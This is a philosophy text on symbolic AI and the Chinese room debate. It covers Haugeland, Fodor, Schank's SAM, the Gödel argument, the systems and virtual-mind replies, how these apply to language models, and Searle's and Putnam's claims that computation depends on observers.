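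The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* adapts an example of Haugeland's which suggests that not every interpretation of a system's symbols works equally well. A machine plays a game with the letters *a* to *n*. Given "aka" it adds "ce", and given "cgmami" it adds "egj". If *a* is 7, *k* is plus, *c* is 1 and *e* is 4, the first result is 7 + 7 = 14. With suitable values for the other letters, the second is 12 × 7 × 5 = 420. A different assignment turns the first result into 0 + 0 = 24. There are over 87 billion ways to match the fourteen letters with ten digits and four arithmetical signs, and nearly all of them produce nonsense or falsehoods. Haugeland took the rarity of successful interpretations as a sign that they reflect a real relation between tokens and numbers. However, that relation is a match of patterns, which is much easier to achieve than the causal access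 that Newell and Simon required.

Rules that preserve truth are enough for arithmetic but not for conversation. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, the false answer "Chicago" is at least relevant, unlike the true statement "2 + 7 = 9". Haugeland thought that a program meant to do more than arithmetic would need rules that preserve good sense, and that nobody knew what those rules were. He considered this one of the deepest problems facing cognitive science.

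### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor developed the idea into a theory of the human mind. He held that people think in an inner system of representations that, like a language, has a syntax and a semantics, and he called it the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines a mental representation as a mental item with semantic properties, such as a meaning or a condition under which it is true. To believe that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to a representation with that meaning, and to hope or doubt it is to stand in a different relation to the same representation. Complex representations consist of simpler ones, which Fodor later used in an argument against neural networks.

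Fodor added a restriction, the *formality condition*, in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design* (1981). Under this condition, mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations, roughly their shapes, and not to their meaning, reference or truth. Fodor admitted that he could not define "formal" exactly, because nobody had a complete list of semantic properties. If Peter thinks both that Sam is silly and that Sally is depressed, the condition requires the two representations in his head to differ in form, because a difference in meaning alone would not affect his thinking. The condition also rules out a computational psychology of knowledge, because a person can know only what is true and truth is not a formal property, so psychologists who accept it have to study belief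 instead.

Fodor's example was SHRDLU, Winograd's program for manipulating toy blocks that existed only in simulation. Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real. Fodor joked that the program was in the position Descartes feared, a computer dreaming that it was a robot. Its processing would have been the same if a camera had supplied identical data about a real table.

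This is compatible with Newell and Simon's claim that a symbol gives access to its object, because formality concerns how the processes inside a system handle an expression, and designation concerns what the expression is causally connected to. If an electrician swaps the cables to rooms 12 and 14, the hotel's computer runs through the same steps as before, but HEATER-12 now designates the heater in room 14. A supporter of symbolic AI can therefore agree that form does not fix meaning, and claim only that the processes respond to form alone.

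Fodor accepted mental representations mainly because he saw no remotely plausible alternative and because research based on them had gone well. Like Newell and Simon's argument from the lack of rivals, his argument could lose its force as soon as somebody produced a plausible rival.

### A program that answered questions about restaurants

One of the story programs from Schank's group at Yale was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, defined a script as a fixed sequence of actions that makes up a familiar situation. His restaurant script has roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and it gives the customer's reason for coming, which is to become less hungry and more content. It has four scenes:

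| Scene | Stored actions |
|---|---|
| Entering | Go in, find a table, go to it, sit down |
| Ordering | Receive the menu, read it, decide, tell the waitress |
| Eating | Receive the food, eat it |
| Exiting | Ask for the check, tip the waitress, go to the cashier, pay, leave |

The program stored each action as a symbol from a small vocabulary. INGEST stood for eating, PTRANS for a change of place and ATRANS for a change of possession. In the script, each action produced the conditions for the next. Lehnert (1975), in *What Makes SAM Run?*, explains that the script also contained alternative paths for common problems, such as a full restaurant or a dish that has run out.

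*Understanding Connected Text*, a set of teaching slides, reproduces one of SAM's stories. John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog. The waiter says there are none, so John asks for a hamburger. It arrives burnt, and John leaves. Did he eat it? Schank's and Lehnert's descriptions suggest that the program would reach its answer roughly as follows:

1. It translates the first sentence into a PTRANS expression, with John as the person who moves and a restaurant as the destination. In this context "restaurant" calls up the script, and John fills the role of customer.
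2. It matches the hot dog and the hamburger to the ordering scene, using a path for a dish that is not available. It also adds events that the story leaves out, such as John sitting down.
3. It matches the arrival of the hamburger to "receive the food". But the burnt food blocks the script's main goal, eating, so the program now expects John either to solve the problem or to react to it.
4. John's departure matches one of the expected reactions. The program links the burnt hamburger to anger and the anger to leaving. The path it has followed through the script includes neither eating nor paying.
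5. It translates the question into an INGEST expression, compares this with its record of the story and finds that the event did not take place. The answer is no, and the blocked goal supplies the reason.

In the recorded session, someone asked why John didn't eat the hamburger, and the program answered that it was overdone. It also said that John had not paid, because he was angry and left. When asked whether he had sat down, it answered "Probably." The story mentions neither eating nor paying, so the program had to draw on its script for those answers.

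Schank thought that understanding something meant fitting new information into an already organised view of the world, and he wrote that there could be little understanding without scripts and plans. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Schank and Abelson therefore described SAM as able to use scripts to understand. By this standard, understanding consists of filling gaps, forming expectations and explaining events, and requires no connection with actual food. SAM did these things for some restaurant stories. But it could neither affect a hamburger nor respond to one, so by Newell and Simon's definition its symbol for a hamburger designated nothing outside the computer. Searle based his Chinese room on SAM.

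SAM depended heavily on stories staying close to its scripts. Lehnert noted that smoke from a barbecue pit is normal in a steak house and smoke from a wall is not, and that telling the two apart would take knowledge beyond the script. Schank gave the example of a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and goes to get some arsenic. No sensible programmer would write a script for that, so Schank proposed more general structures called plans, which link goals to ways of achieving them. In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could supply a script for every possible story.

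A related program, FRUMP, once processed the headline "Pope's death shakes the Western Hemisphere" and reported that the Pope had died and that there had been an earthquake. The mistake shows how a program can apply a script for the wrong situation when a word has more than one use.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

Haugeland distinguished two ways of attacking the idea that minds are semantic engines. A critic can say that no drink made from coal tar would be wine, whatever it tasted like, or that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine in the first place. The best-known mathematical argument against machine minds is of the latter kind, since it is meant to show that people can do something no machine can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).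 In outline:

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician can prove. A formal system, F, then describes everything the machine can prove.
2. F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial.
3. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent system of this kind there is an arithmetical sentence, G, that the system cannot prove. He constructed G so that it is true exactly if F cannot prove it.
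4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.
6. The same reasoning works for any machine, so no machine is equivalent to the mathematician's mind.

The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that the fourth step claims too much. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If the mathematician's abilities are those of F, then the mathematician cannot prove F's consistency either, and so has no advantage over the machine.

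Lucas answered that people are basically consistent because they withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. But a machine could also withdraw conflicting statements. Haugeland's remarks on heuristics help explain this, since a computer can follow its rules perfectly even when those rules are fallible guides to chess or arithmetic. A machine that made and corrected mathematical mistakes would not have to be a consistent system like F, even though every step in its hardware was correct.

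Penrose put more weight on mathematical insight. Someone who sees that all of F's axioms and rules are sound should accept that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true. This reasoning works for systems that people can examine in full. A system that matched all of a mathematician's reasoning might be far too complicated for anyone to see that it was sound. Insight can also fail with short lists of axioms. In 1902, for example, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege pointing out a contradiction in the system on which Frege had hoped to base arithmetic.

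The reply removes this reason for believing that people surpass every machine, but it does not rule out that they do or prove that the mind is a machine. The argument would apply to every computer program, symbolic or not, and it concerns a very special kind of sentence. It gives no reason to expect machines to be bad at mathematics, and recent AI systems are very good at it.

### The hypothesis in 2026

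The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, not collections of hand-written symbols and rules. Whether they are counterexamples to the necessity claim depends on the level at which we describe them. As Haugeland pointed out, one physical object can be several machines at once. At a low level, a language model is a program on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols that stand for numbers. If that were enough to satisfy the claim, nothing that runs on a computer could refute it, and the claim would not explain what makes language models capable. Newell and Simon wanted a more informative claim, since they said their hypothesis was specifically about the architecture of intelligent systems.

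The network itself mainly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers, and no programmer supplied it with a stock of expressions like SAM's. This does not settle the question, because language models read and write strings of symbols, and many work through problems in writing or run programs they have written. Training may also have produced internal structures that function as symbols, which researchers could find only by examining the network. But supporters of the necessity claim can no longer argue that it has no rival, because neural networks are a specific and successful alternative account of how a machine can act intelligently. Supporters now have to show that such networks contain symbol systems.

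The sufficiency claim has done better, at least as Newell and Simon worded it. Digital computers are physical symbol systems apart from their limited memory, and they run the neural networks. Every increase in what the networks can do is therefore evidence that people can organise a large symbol system to act intelligently. But symbolic AI researchers were trying to build a different kind of organisation, and no system made only of hand-written symbols and rules has shown comparable breadth. This is a good reason to doubt their method, but it cannot refute the claim that some such system is possible, because there might be a way to organise one that nobody has found.

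## The Chinese room and the reply that the whole system understands

Searle thought a good way to test a theory of the mind was to imagine that your own mind works as the theory says. So in his 1980 paper he imagined taking the place of the computer running Schank's story program and manipulating the symbols himself.

### Three batches of Chinese writing

Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. Finally they give him a third batch, with more English rules for matching its characters to those in the first two and for choosing which characters to hand back. He understands the rules, but he can identify the Chinese characters only by their shapes.

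The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules a program. The person following the rules, whom we can call the operator, hands back characters that they call answers. He doesn't know any of these names. If the story is the one about the burnt hamburger, he looks up some shapes, follows the rules and hands back the characters for "No, he didn't eat it", without knowing that the story mentions food.

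The same people also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers normally. He then supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers in the two languages are equally good, yet he understands the English words and has no idea what the Chinese ones mean, although in Chinese he has everything that a program could give him. In Scientific American (1990) he invited readers to try the experiment with any language they did not know.

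Searle thought it obvious that the operator understands no Chinese, and that Schank's computer, which has nothing the operator lacks, understands none of its stories. He also rejected the claim that such programs explain how people understand stories, but he admitted that he had not disproved it, since understanding English might just be more symbol manipulation of the same kind. He found that incredible and said that nobody had given any reason to believe it.

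Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he put the computer's understanding at zero. He granted that some machines think, including brains, and that Martians might think with brains made of something quite different.

### From the operator to the whole room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the argument in a form close to this:

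1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, because one exception refutes a claim about every system. It also does not depend on how the program works. Searle held that a person could follow any formal rules without understanding, so he did not expect better programming to produce understanding.

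The problem is the phrase "any system that runs it". Schank had not been clear about what this system was. In a 1978 paper, he attributed understanding to the computer in the title but to the program in the text. In the room, the operator carries out the steps, but the rules are in a book and the intermediate results are on paper. A supporter of strong AI can therefore restate the claim as "whenever the right program runs, *something* comes to understand Chinese". To refute that, Searle has to show that the program could run without anything there understanding Chinese, but his example directly shows only that the operator doesn't understand it.

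Searle needs a further premise to get from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here understands", roughly that any understanding the program produced would belong to the operator. Many critics denied this premise. Others accepted that nothing in the room understands but proposed a different machine, such as a computer placed in a robot or one that simulates a brain.

### The systems reply

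According to the systems reply, the operator does not understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system consists of the operator, the rulebook, the stored characters and the scratch paper. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions but which nobody expects to understand anything by itself.

Functionalists have a particular reason to consider the whole system, because they define a belief by its causal role. If anything in the room has the role of a belief that the customer left hungry, it is some pattern of marks on paper, together with the rules that act on it. Nothing in the operator's thinking has that role. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, added that Searle had put a conscious person where a computer has an unconscious part. Readers naturally ask what the situation is like for that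 person, and so overlook the system.

Searle said he was embarrassed to have to answer the systems reply, since he found it so implausible that adding bits of paper to a person who knows no Chinese could produce something that understands it. He answered by imagining that the operator memorises the rulebook and all the stored characters, does every calculation in his head and works outdoors. The operator would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, because everything in the system is in the operator. Functionalists can hardly object to the memorising, since by their own theory it should not matter whether a rule is on paper or in somebody's memory.

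But the argument assumes that if something inside a person understands Chinese, the person does too. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing, pointed out that we do not usually reason this way. Parts of a cricketer's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a ball, although the cricketer could not. It is no safer to infer that a whole lacks an ability because its parts lack it. As the Churchlands observed, no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

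Memorising the rules also changes less than it seems to. In *Block's Reply*, Block points out that the operator now has mental versions of the rulebook and the paper, and copies characters between imagined sheets instead of real ones. If the original system understood Chinese, so does the memorised one.

Dennett thought Searle persistently misread the reply. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that nobody claims the system gives the *operator* new powers, only that the system itself has them. Dennett had earlier said that he understood English but his brain didn't. Searle retorted that this was like saying that he digested pizza but his stomach didn't. Dennett replied that the comparison looks very different if we replace "digest" with "eat" or "enjoy". Both had a point, because some verbs apply to both a person and the relevant organ, while others apply only to the person.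 The exchange therefore doesn't settle whether understanding belongs to the operator, to the system or to neither.

### Two minds in one head

Searle had considered the suggestion that an operator who memorised the rules would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answered that the two would be nothing like each other, because the English subsystem would know that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one would know only that one squiggle follows another. He added that the Chinese subsystem is really just part of the English one, since the operator is following rules in English.

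The philosopher David Cole, and later Block, thought the case would be more like multiple personality, with two persons in one head, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese. The English speaker would sincerely report that he understood no Chinese, but his report would not be evidence about the other person. If someone asked in Chinese whether the word for hamburger meant anything, the answer would be yes. Searle could dismiss this answer on the ground that a program produced it, but he would then be relying on his view of what programs can do, and no longer on the operator's report about himself.

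Marvin Minsky of MIT made a related suggestion in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. They proposed that a running program might create a new mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system, an idea philosophers now call the virtual mind reply. Minsky supposed that this mind and the operator would each have their own experiences, perhaps on different timescales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such minds to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, without itself being both clever and stupid.

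On this view, supporters of strong AI should claim only that running the program creates understanding, and leave open who or what has it. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, endorsed the point in 1989 while discussing an imaginary computer made of water buckets. He held that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once in the same physical system, and had never adequately answered this criticism.

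Cole's best argument depends on what a real conversation would be like. Schank's program answered a few questions about other people's visits to restaurants. But Searle meant his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could pass for a person in unrestricted conversation. People outside the room might then ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, where he lives, what he had for breakfast and what he thinks of Mao. Suppose the operator is a tall Californian who had toast and has no opinion of Mao. The answers might describe a short man from Shanghai who had rice porridge and admires Mao. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

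1. The Chinese answers express beliefs, memories and attitudes that the operator doesn't have, and his own play no part in producing them.
2. If a mind understands the questions and is giving these answers, the beliefs, memories and attitudes are its own.
3. So if any mind understands the questions, it is not the operator's.

Cole also imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker might describe different lives, and each might deny knowing the other's language. If both understand the questions, they are two minds, because one mind could not both know and not know Korean. Neither could then be identical with the operator, or with the one system that produces both.

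Cole's reasoning is convincing, but his conclusion is conditional. A novelist can write letters from a short admirer of Mao, expressing beliefs the novelist doesn't hold, without there being a second person who holds them. The program's answers might be like those letters. Cole gives a good reason to think that the operator's ignorance is the wrong evidence, but he doesn't give any for believing that a second mind exists.

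Penrose, who also argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not programs, imagined the room enlarged to the size of India, with the inhabitants carrying out the steps. He could not believe that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on their own consciousness. But a neuron also contributes to understanding without, as far as anyone knows, being aware of it, so the workers' not noticing any understanding is weak evidence that the whole system has none.

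### Who has to prove what

Searle accused supporters of the systems reply of begging the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese. He thought their only reason was that the system passes Turing's test. He had designed the room to show that something could pass the test without understanding, so they could not simply appeal to the test.

This is a fair criticism of some versions of the reply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, argued that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese would have to understand it, which assumes what Searle denied. But Copeland claimed only that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Anyone who claims to have refuted a theory has to rule out every way it could be true, so a critic only has to find one that remains. Michael Shaffer argued in 2009 that the familiar versions of the reply do beg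 the question, but that the reply succeeds if it is limited to the claim that understanding could emerge from complex manipulation of symbols.

Searle also thought that the systems reply has absurd consequences. We can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as its input. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for a mind, then stomachs, hearts and livers have minds too. Supporters of strong AI can answer that only the right program is enough, and that no stomach runs a program for answering questions in Chinese. Searle replied that the Chinese characters carry information only for the people outside, who could also interpret digestion as information. His objection therefore depends on whether running a certain program is a fact about a machine or only a way of describing it.

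The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defended Searle, writing in 1989 that the argument looked valid and certainly worked against the systems reply. For him the issue was whether a program *itself* understands, and he later argued that the room lacks feeling, including the feeling of understanding something. If understanding requires such a feeling, the operator is well placed to report that he lacks it, but he cannot report whether the whole system does.

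Harnad scorned virtual minds as a desperate resort to metaphysics, and he had some reason to. If we met a man who had memorised a huge book of rules, we would suspect that his head contained a second person only if we already thought that rules could produce one. The virtual mind reply therefore gives no positive support to strong AI. But Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, and that requires more than showing that the second mind is unlikely or that nobody has found evidence of it.

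Herbert Simon, co-author of the physical symbol system hypothesis, made a partial concession to Searle in a 2002 paper with Stuart Eisenstadt. They distinguished "logical" strong AI, the thesis that any program that passes Turing's test necessarily understands, from "empirical" strong AI, the thesis that people can program a computer to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding. They accepted that Searle had refuted the logical thesis but argued that existing programs confirmed the empirical one, since some had learned to associate words with things detected by sensors. Their distinction seems the right way to divide the question. But the room refutes even the logical thesis only if something in the room passes the test and nothing in it understands, which defenders of the systems reply dispute.

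### Can we trust our reaction to the room?

In his commentary on Searle's paper, Block said the argument gets its force from the intuition that certain things do not think, but he thought good theories sometimes override intuitions. Scientists might discover that people and some computers belong to the same natural kind, a grouping that is important for explaining things. We might then have to adjust our concept of understanding, as people once had to stop counting whales as fish. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", his name for a thought experiment that works by provoking a strong reaction.

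The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar reaction about three hundred years ago. He imagined a thinking machine as large as a mill and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals between neurons. If the reaction proved that the mill could not think, it would also prove that brains do not think. Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would find it implausible that together they could produce somebody who understood English, and they would be wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker cited a science-fiction story in which aliens cannot believe that creatures with heads full of meat can think.

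People tend to react to Searle's example by concluding that the operator doesn't understand Chinese and that nothing else in the room does either. These comparisons cast doubt only on the second conclusion. The first hardly depends on intuition, since the operator couldn't pick out a hamburger if someone showed him the Chinese word for it. Larry Hauser suggested that the operator might understand Chinese without being aware of it, but an understanding that he couldn't use to order a meal would scarcely be his. The second conclusion is much less secure because we have no ordinary experience of people who follow enough rules to hold a conversation in an unknown language, so we have had no chance to check our judgements about such systems.

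One reason to distrust this second reaction is that the room would be extremely slow. Dennett argued in 1987 that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense. If he was right, a fast computer might be intelligent even though the room, running the same program, was not. Maudlin disagreed, arguing that even an extremely slow system could think or be conscious. Block's example of slow-talking aliens supports Maudlin, who seems right about understanding. Someone who takes a month to write a letter can still show in it that they understood the question perfectly. But slowness could explain why the room does not seem to us to have a mind.

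The Churchlands used the frequency of light to make a similar point in *Scientific American*. In their "luminous room", someone who doubts James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves shakes a magnet in the dark. A moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so he concludes that Maxwell was wrong. His mistake is to move the magnet only a few times a second, when visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Pinker thought that Searle had made the same mistake by slowing a computation down until nobody would recognise it as understanding.

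The luminous room shows that it can be a mistake to reject a theory because we fail to notice its predicted effect in an extreme case, but it does not show that the Chinese room understands anything. Physicists can explain why we do not see the magnet's waves because they know which frequencies our eyes respond to, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of which computations, at what speed, would amount to understanding. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they thought this was because it uses the wrong kind of computation, and they had more hope for brain-like networks.

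Searle answered the connectionists with the Chinese gym. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes many people who speak only English working side by side in a gymnasium, each following a small set of rules, and together producing perfect answers in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group understands Chinese. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name Dneprov, had published a similar story in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. A character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

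The gym makes it hard to believe that understanding appears merely because many processors do the work of one. But it also deprives Searle of his best evidence, which was his own account of what he would and would not understand in the original room, because nobody in the gym can speak for the group. His claim that the group doesn't understand is therefore just an intuition, and Copeland thought the mistake of arguing from the parts to the whole was even more glaring here. Searle could avoid this problem by having one person do everybody's job in turn, since an ordinary computer can simulate a network in the same way, but that would take him back to the original room and the systems reply.

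### Which part of a language model would understand?

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as useless because it assumes a program that can pass Turing's test, which he considered science fiction. This objection is now out of date, since van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that current language models can pass the test. They present Searle's argument as the classic case for denying that such models understand what they read and write. They also cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

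Searle's operator could run a language model as well as any other program. His rulebook would consist mostly of the network's connection strengths, with instructions for multiplying and adding. A network with 100 billion connection strengths typically needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. If the operator did one per second, this would take him more than 6,000 years. The argument has the same structure as before, because it never depended on what the rules were like. But it is hard to see why someone who only does the arithmetic should be expected to know whether anything had understood a question.

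The parts of the room correspond roughly to parts of a chatbot:

| In the room | In a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The operator | The chips that do the arithmetic |
| The rulebook | The trained network, meaning its connection strengths and the code that applies them |
| The scratch paper | The conversation so far and the intermediate results |
| The person whom the answers seem to come from | The conversational character, such as a helpful assistant with a name |

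The chips are the least promising candidate for what understands. The same chips may work on one person's question and a moment later on somebody else's, and a single answer may require many chips. Searle's argument works well against the claim that the chips themselves understand, but hardly anyone makes that claim.

Choi (2026) offers a more serious defence of the network in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejecting Searle's argument by asking what the rulebook would have to contain. A Chinese speaker can answer questions about sums of any size. No finite book could list all the answers, so the book must contain a method of calculation that also works for sums its writers never thought of. A list would not work for ordinary conversation either. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so a table with a reply to each would need far more entries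 than there are atoms in the universe.

Choi defines the *intelligence density* of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C(S) is the length of its full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. A table needs a longer description for every answer added to it, so its density falls towards zero as the table grows. A system *knows* a subject, in Choi's sense, if N keeps growing as the subject gets larger while C stays fixed. For a neural network, C is the total size of the connection strengths, which stays the same however much text the network produces. Choi concludes that the rulebook in Searle's room must know things.

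Choi is right that a finite rulebook could not hold such conversations by looking up stored replies, and the same point applies when people describe language models as doing that. But Searle never assumed a list of replies, and he let his opponents choose any program. Choi defines knowledge so that a program with general methods has it. A short program that multiplies numbers of any length knows multiplication in this sense, and Searle could accept that while denying that the program understands what a number is. Choi sets consciousness aside and leaves the origin of intentionality to another paper.

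The claim that the rulebook knows is also odd, because a book on a shelf cannot answer questions. Choi accepts that the computation has to happen somewhere, and says that the computer and its rules together generate the intelligence. Choi insists that this is not the systems reply, but the two positions seem very similar.

Many language models now work inside a larger program, called a harness, that stores their notes, gives them tools and calls them repeatedly until a task is finished. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask whether we should judge the model alone or the whole system. The choice can change the result, just as the rulebook in the Chinese room can do more when combined with scratch paper. Models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably well once they had explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Some models can name a celebrity's parent but cannot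 name the celebrity when given the parent. They answer easily if the relevant facts are in the conversation.

This supports part of the systems reply, since anyone who tested only the operator or only the book would underestimate what the room can do. But a difference in ability does not establish the reply's claim that the whole *understands*. Van Duijn and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether acting in the world with tools changes how a model represents what words mean.

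Cole's argument favours the conversational character as the candidate for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as a familiar example of a virtual agent. The same network can speak as a Chinese chemist in one conversation and as an English teenager who knows no chemistry in another. The network cannot both know and not know chemistry in the same sense, so if anything has the beliefs expressed in these answers, it is more likely to be the character than the network.

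The comparison with a novelist is especially troubling here, though, because developers train language models on huge amounts of fiction as well as fact, and the models will write as an invented person whenever a user asks. Even the default character may have no settled beliefs. In 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words, but when asked shortly afterwards about Searle's argument, it said that it lacked genuine comprehension. Cole infers from the answers that there is someone who believes them, and that inference is much weaker when the answers contradict each other. Developers could train a model to answer consistently about its own understanding, but that consistency would then mostly reflect its training.

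## Is a running program only syntax?

Searle also had a general argument against strong AI that mentions neither a room nor an operator, so critics cannot answer it by asking whether he looked for understanding in the right place. Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, presented it to BBC listeners in the second of his Reith Lectures. In a slightly different order, it runs:

1. Formal, or syntactic, structure is all that defines a computer program.
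2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself to give a system a mind.

### Which premise the room supports

Searle took the first premise to be true by definition. The same program can run on many kinds of hardware, so its definition cannot mention any of them. He thought the second was an obvious fact. A wish for a cold beer has a particular content. Even if the wish were a string of symbols in the head, the string would need a meaning to be about beer.

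The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. In Scientific American, Searle said the room had demonstrated this premise, but also that at one level it was true by definition. In the lecture he called the room a reminder of something we knew all along. On one interpretation, the premise hardly needs a demonstration, because nobody can work out what a word means from its shape alone. The letters "gift", for example, spell a present in English and poison in German. Supporters of strong AI can accept that. They deny the stronger claim that a system could follow all the right rules and still have no thoughts about anything, and no definition settles whether that claim is true.

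The Churchlands complained that Searle was begging the question, and he replied that anyone who denied the premise would run into contradictions. In his example, the bored operator starts treating the Chinese characters as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Searle asked which meaning the system would then be "giving off", and concluded that the symbols have none of their own. He made the alternative readings sound too easy, because very few interpretations make sense of a long series of symbols, as Haugeland's letter game suggests. Still, nothing guarantees that only one does, and Searle's example is good evidence that form alone does not fix meaning. It leaves open whether meaning could depend on what a program does when it runs.

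### A program on a shelf

Dennett agreed in 1987 that a program lying on a shelf cannot think, but pointed out that strong AI is a theory about running programs. A running program is a physical process that takes time, uses electricity and can move a robot's arm. Searle's first premise is true of the program as an abstract pattern. To reach a conclusion about the running program, he also needs the premise that it has no relevant properties except formal ones.

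Chalmers mocked the missing step in his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) with a parallel argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

A recipe is not crumbly, but a cook who follows it produces something that is.

Searle had already considered whether the hardware might supply what the program lacks. He granted that any real computer has physical effects, and that his own gave off heat and hummed. But if a computer gave off consciousness in the same way, the effect would come from its material, which strong AI says is irrelevant. The same answer works against the parody, up to a point. Unlike a program, a recipe specifies materials, such as the flour and butter that make the cake crumbly, and a cook who followed the steps with sand would get no cake.

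But some effects depend on how a thing is organised and hardly at all on its material. A combination lock that opens only for 4-7-1 can be brass, plastic or electronic. Searle allowed his opponents only two options, abstract symbols with no causal powers or the physics of a particular machine. He left out the causal organisation that all machines running the same program share. He was right about programs if having thoughts is like being crumbly and wrong if it is more like being locked, but his premises don't establish which it is.

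Boden went further in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), arguing that a program is more than uninterpreted marks. An instruction to compare two strings makes the computer compare them, and Boden thought this connection between an instruction and its effect was already a very simple kind of meaning. Her idea resembles Newell and Simon's definition of interpretation. It plausibly explains what "compare" means to a computer, but not how any symbol in Schank's program could be about hamburgers.

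### The wall that runs a word processor

By 1990 Searle thought he had conceded too much in saying that computers have syntax. In the address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that nothing is a computer in its own right. A physicist can discover a machine's mass and the voltages in its circuits, but not that a certain voltage is a 1, because somebody has to assign the 1s and 0s. He summed this up by saying that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, and distinguished it from his Chinese room argument that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax.

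Searle had already said in a Reith Lecture that a pen on a desk could count as a computer with a very boring program, "Stay there". He now argued that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. A big enough wall would match any program, including whatever program a brain might run. If that is all it takes to run a program, we learn nothing special about brains from the theory that the mind is a program.

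Searle contrasted computers with carburettors. People can make a carburettor from various metals, but nobody would try to make one from pigeons, because a carburettor must produce a certain physical effect. According to Searle, a computer needs only an assignment of symbols. When the biologist John Maynard Smith treated whether the brain is a digital computer as a simple question of fact, Searle objected in The New York Review of Books that it was not one.

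### Putnam's proof

Searle only sketched the case of the wall. Putnam had given a proof of a similar result in the appendix to *Representation and Reality*. He claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, realises every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) quotes and examines Putnam's proof.

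A traffic-light controller with three states can serve as an example. Once a minute it changes from Red to Green, from Green to Amber or from Amber to Red. To show that a rock realises this controller between 12:00 and 12:06, Putnam would argue as follows:

1. Light and gravity from outside keep changing the rock in tiny ways, so its complete physical state never repeats.
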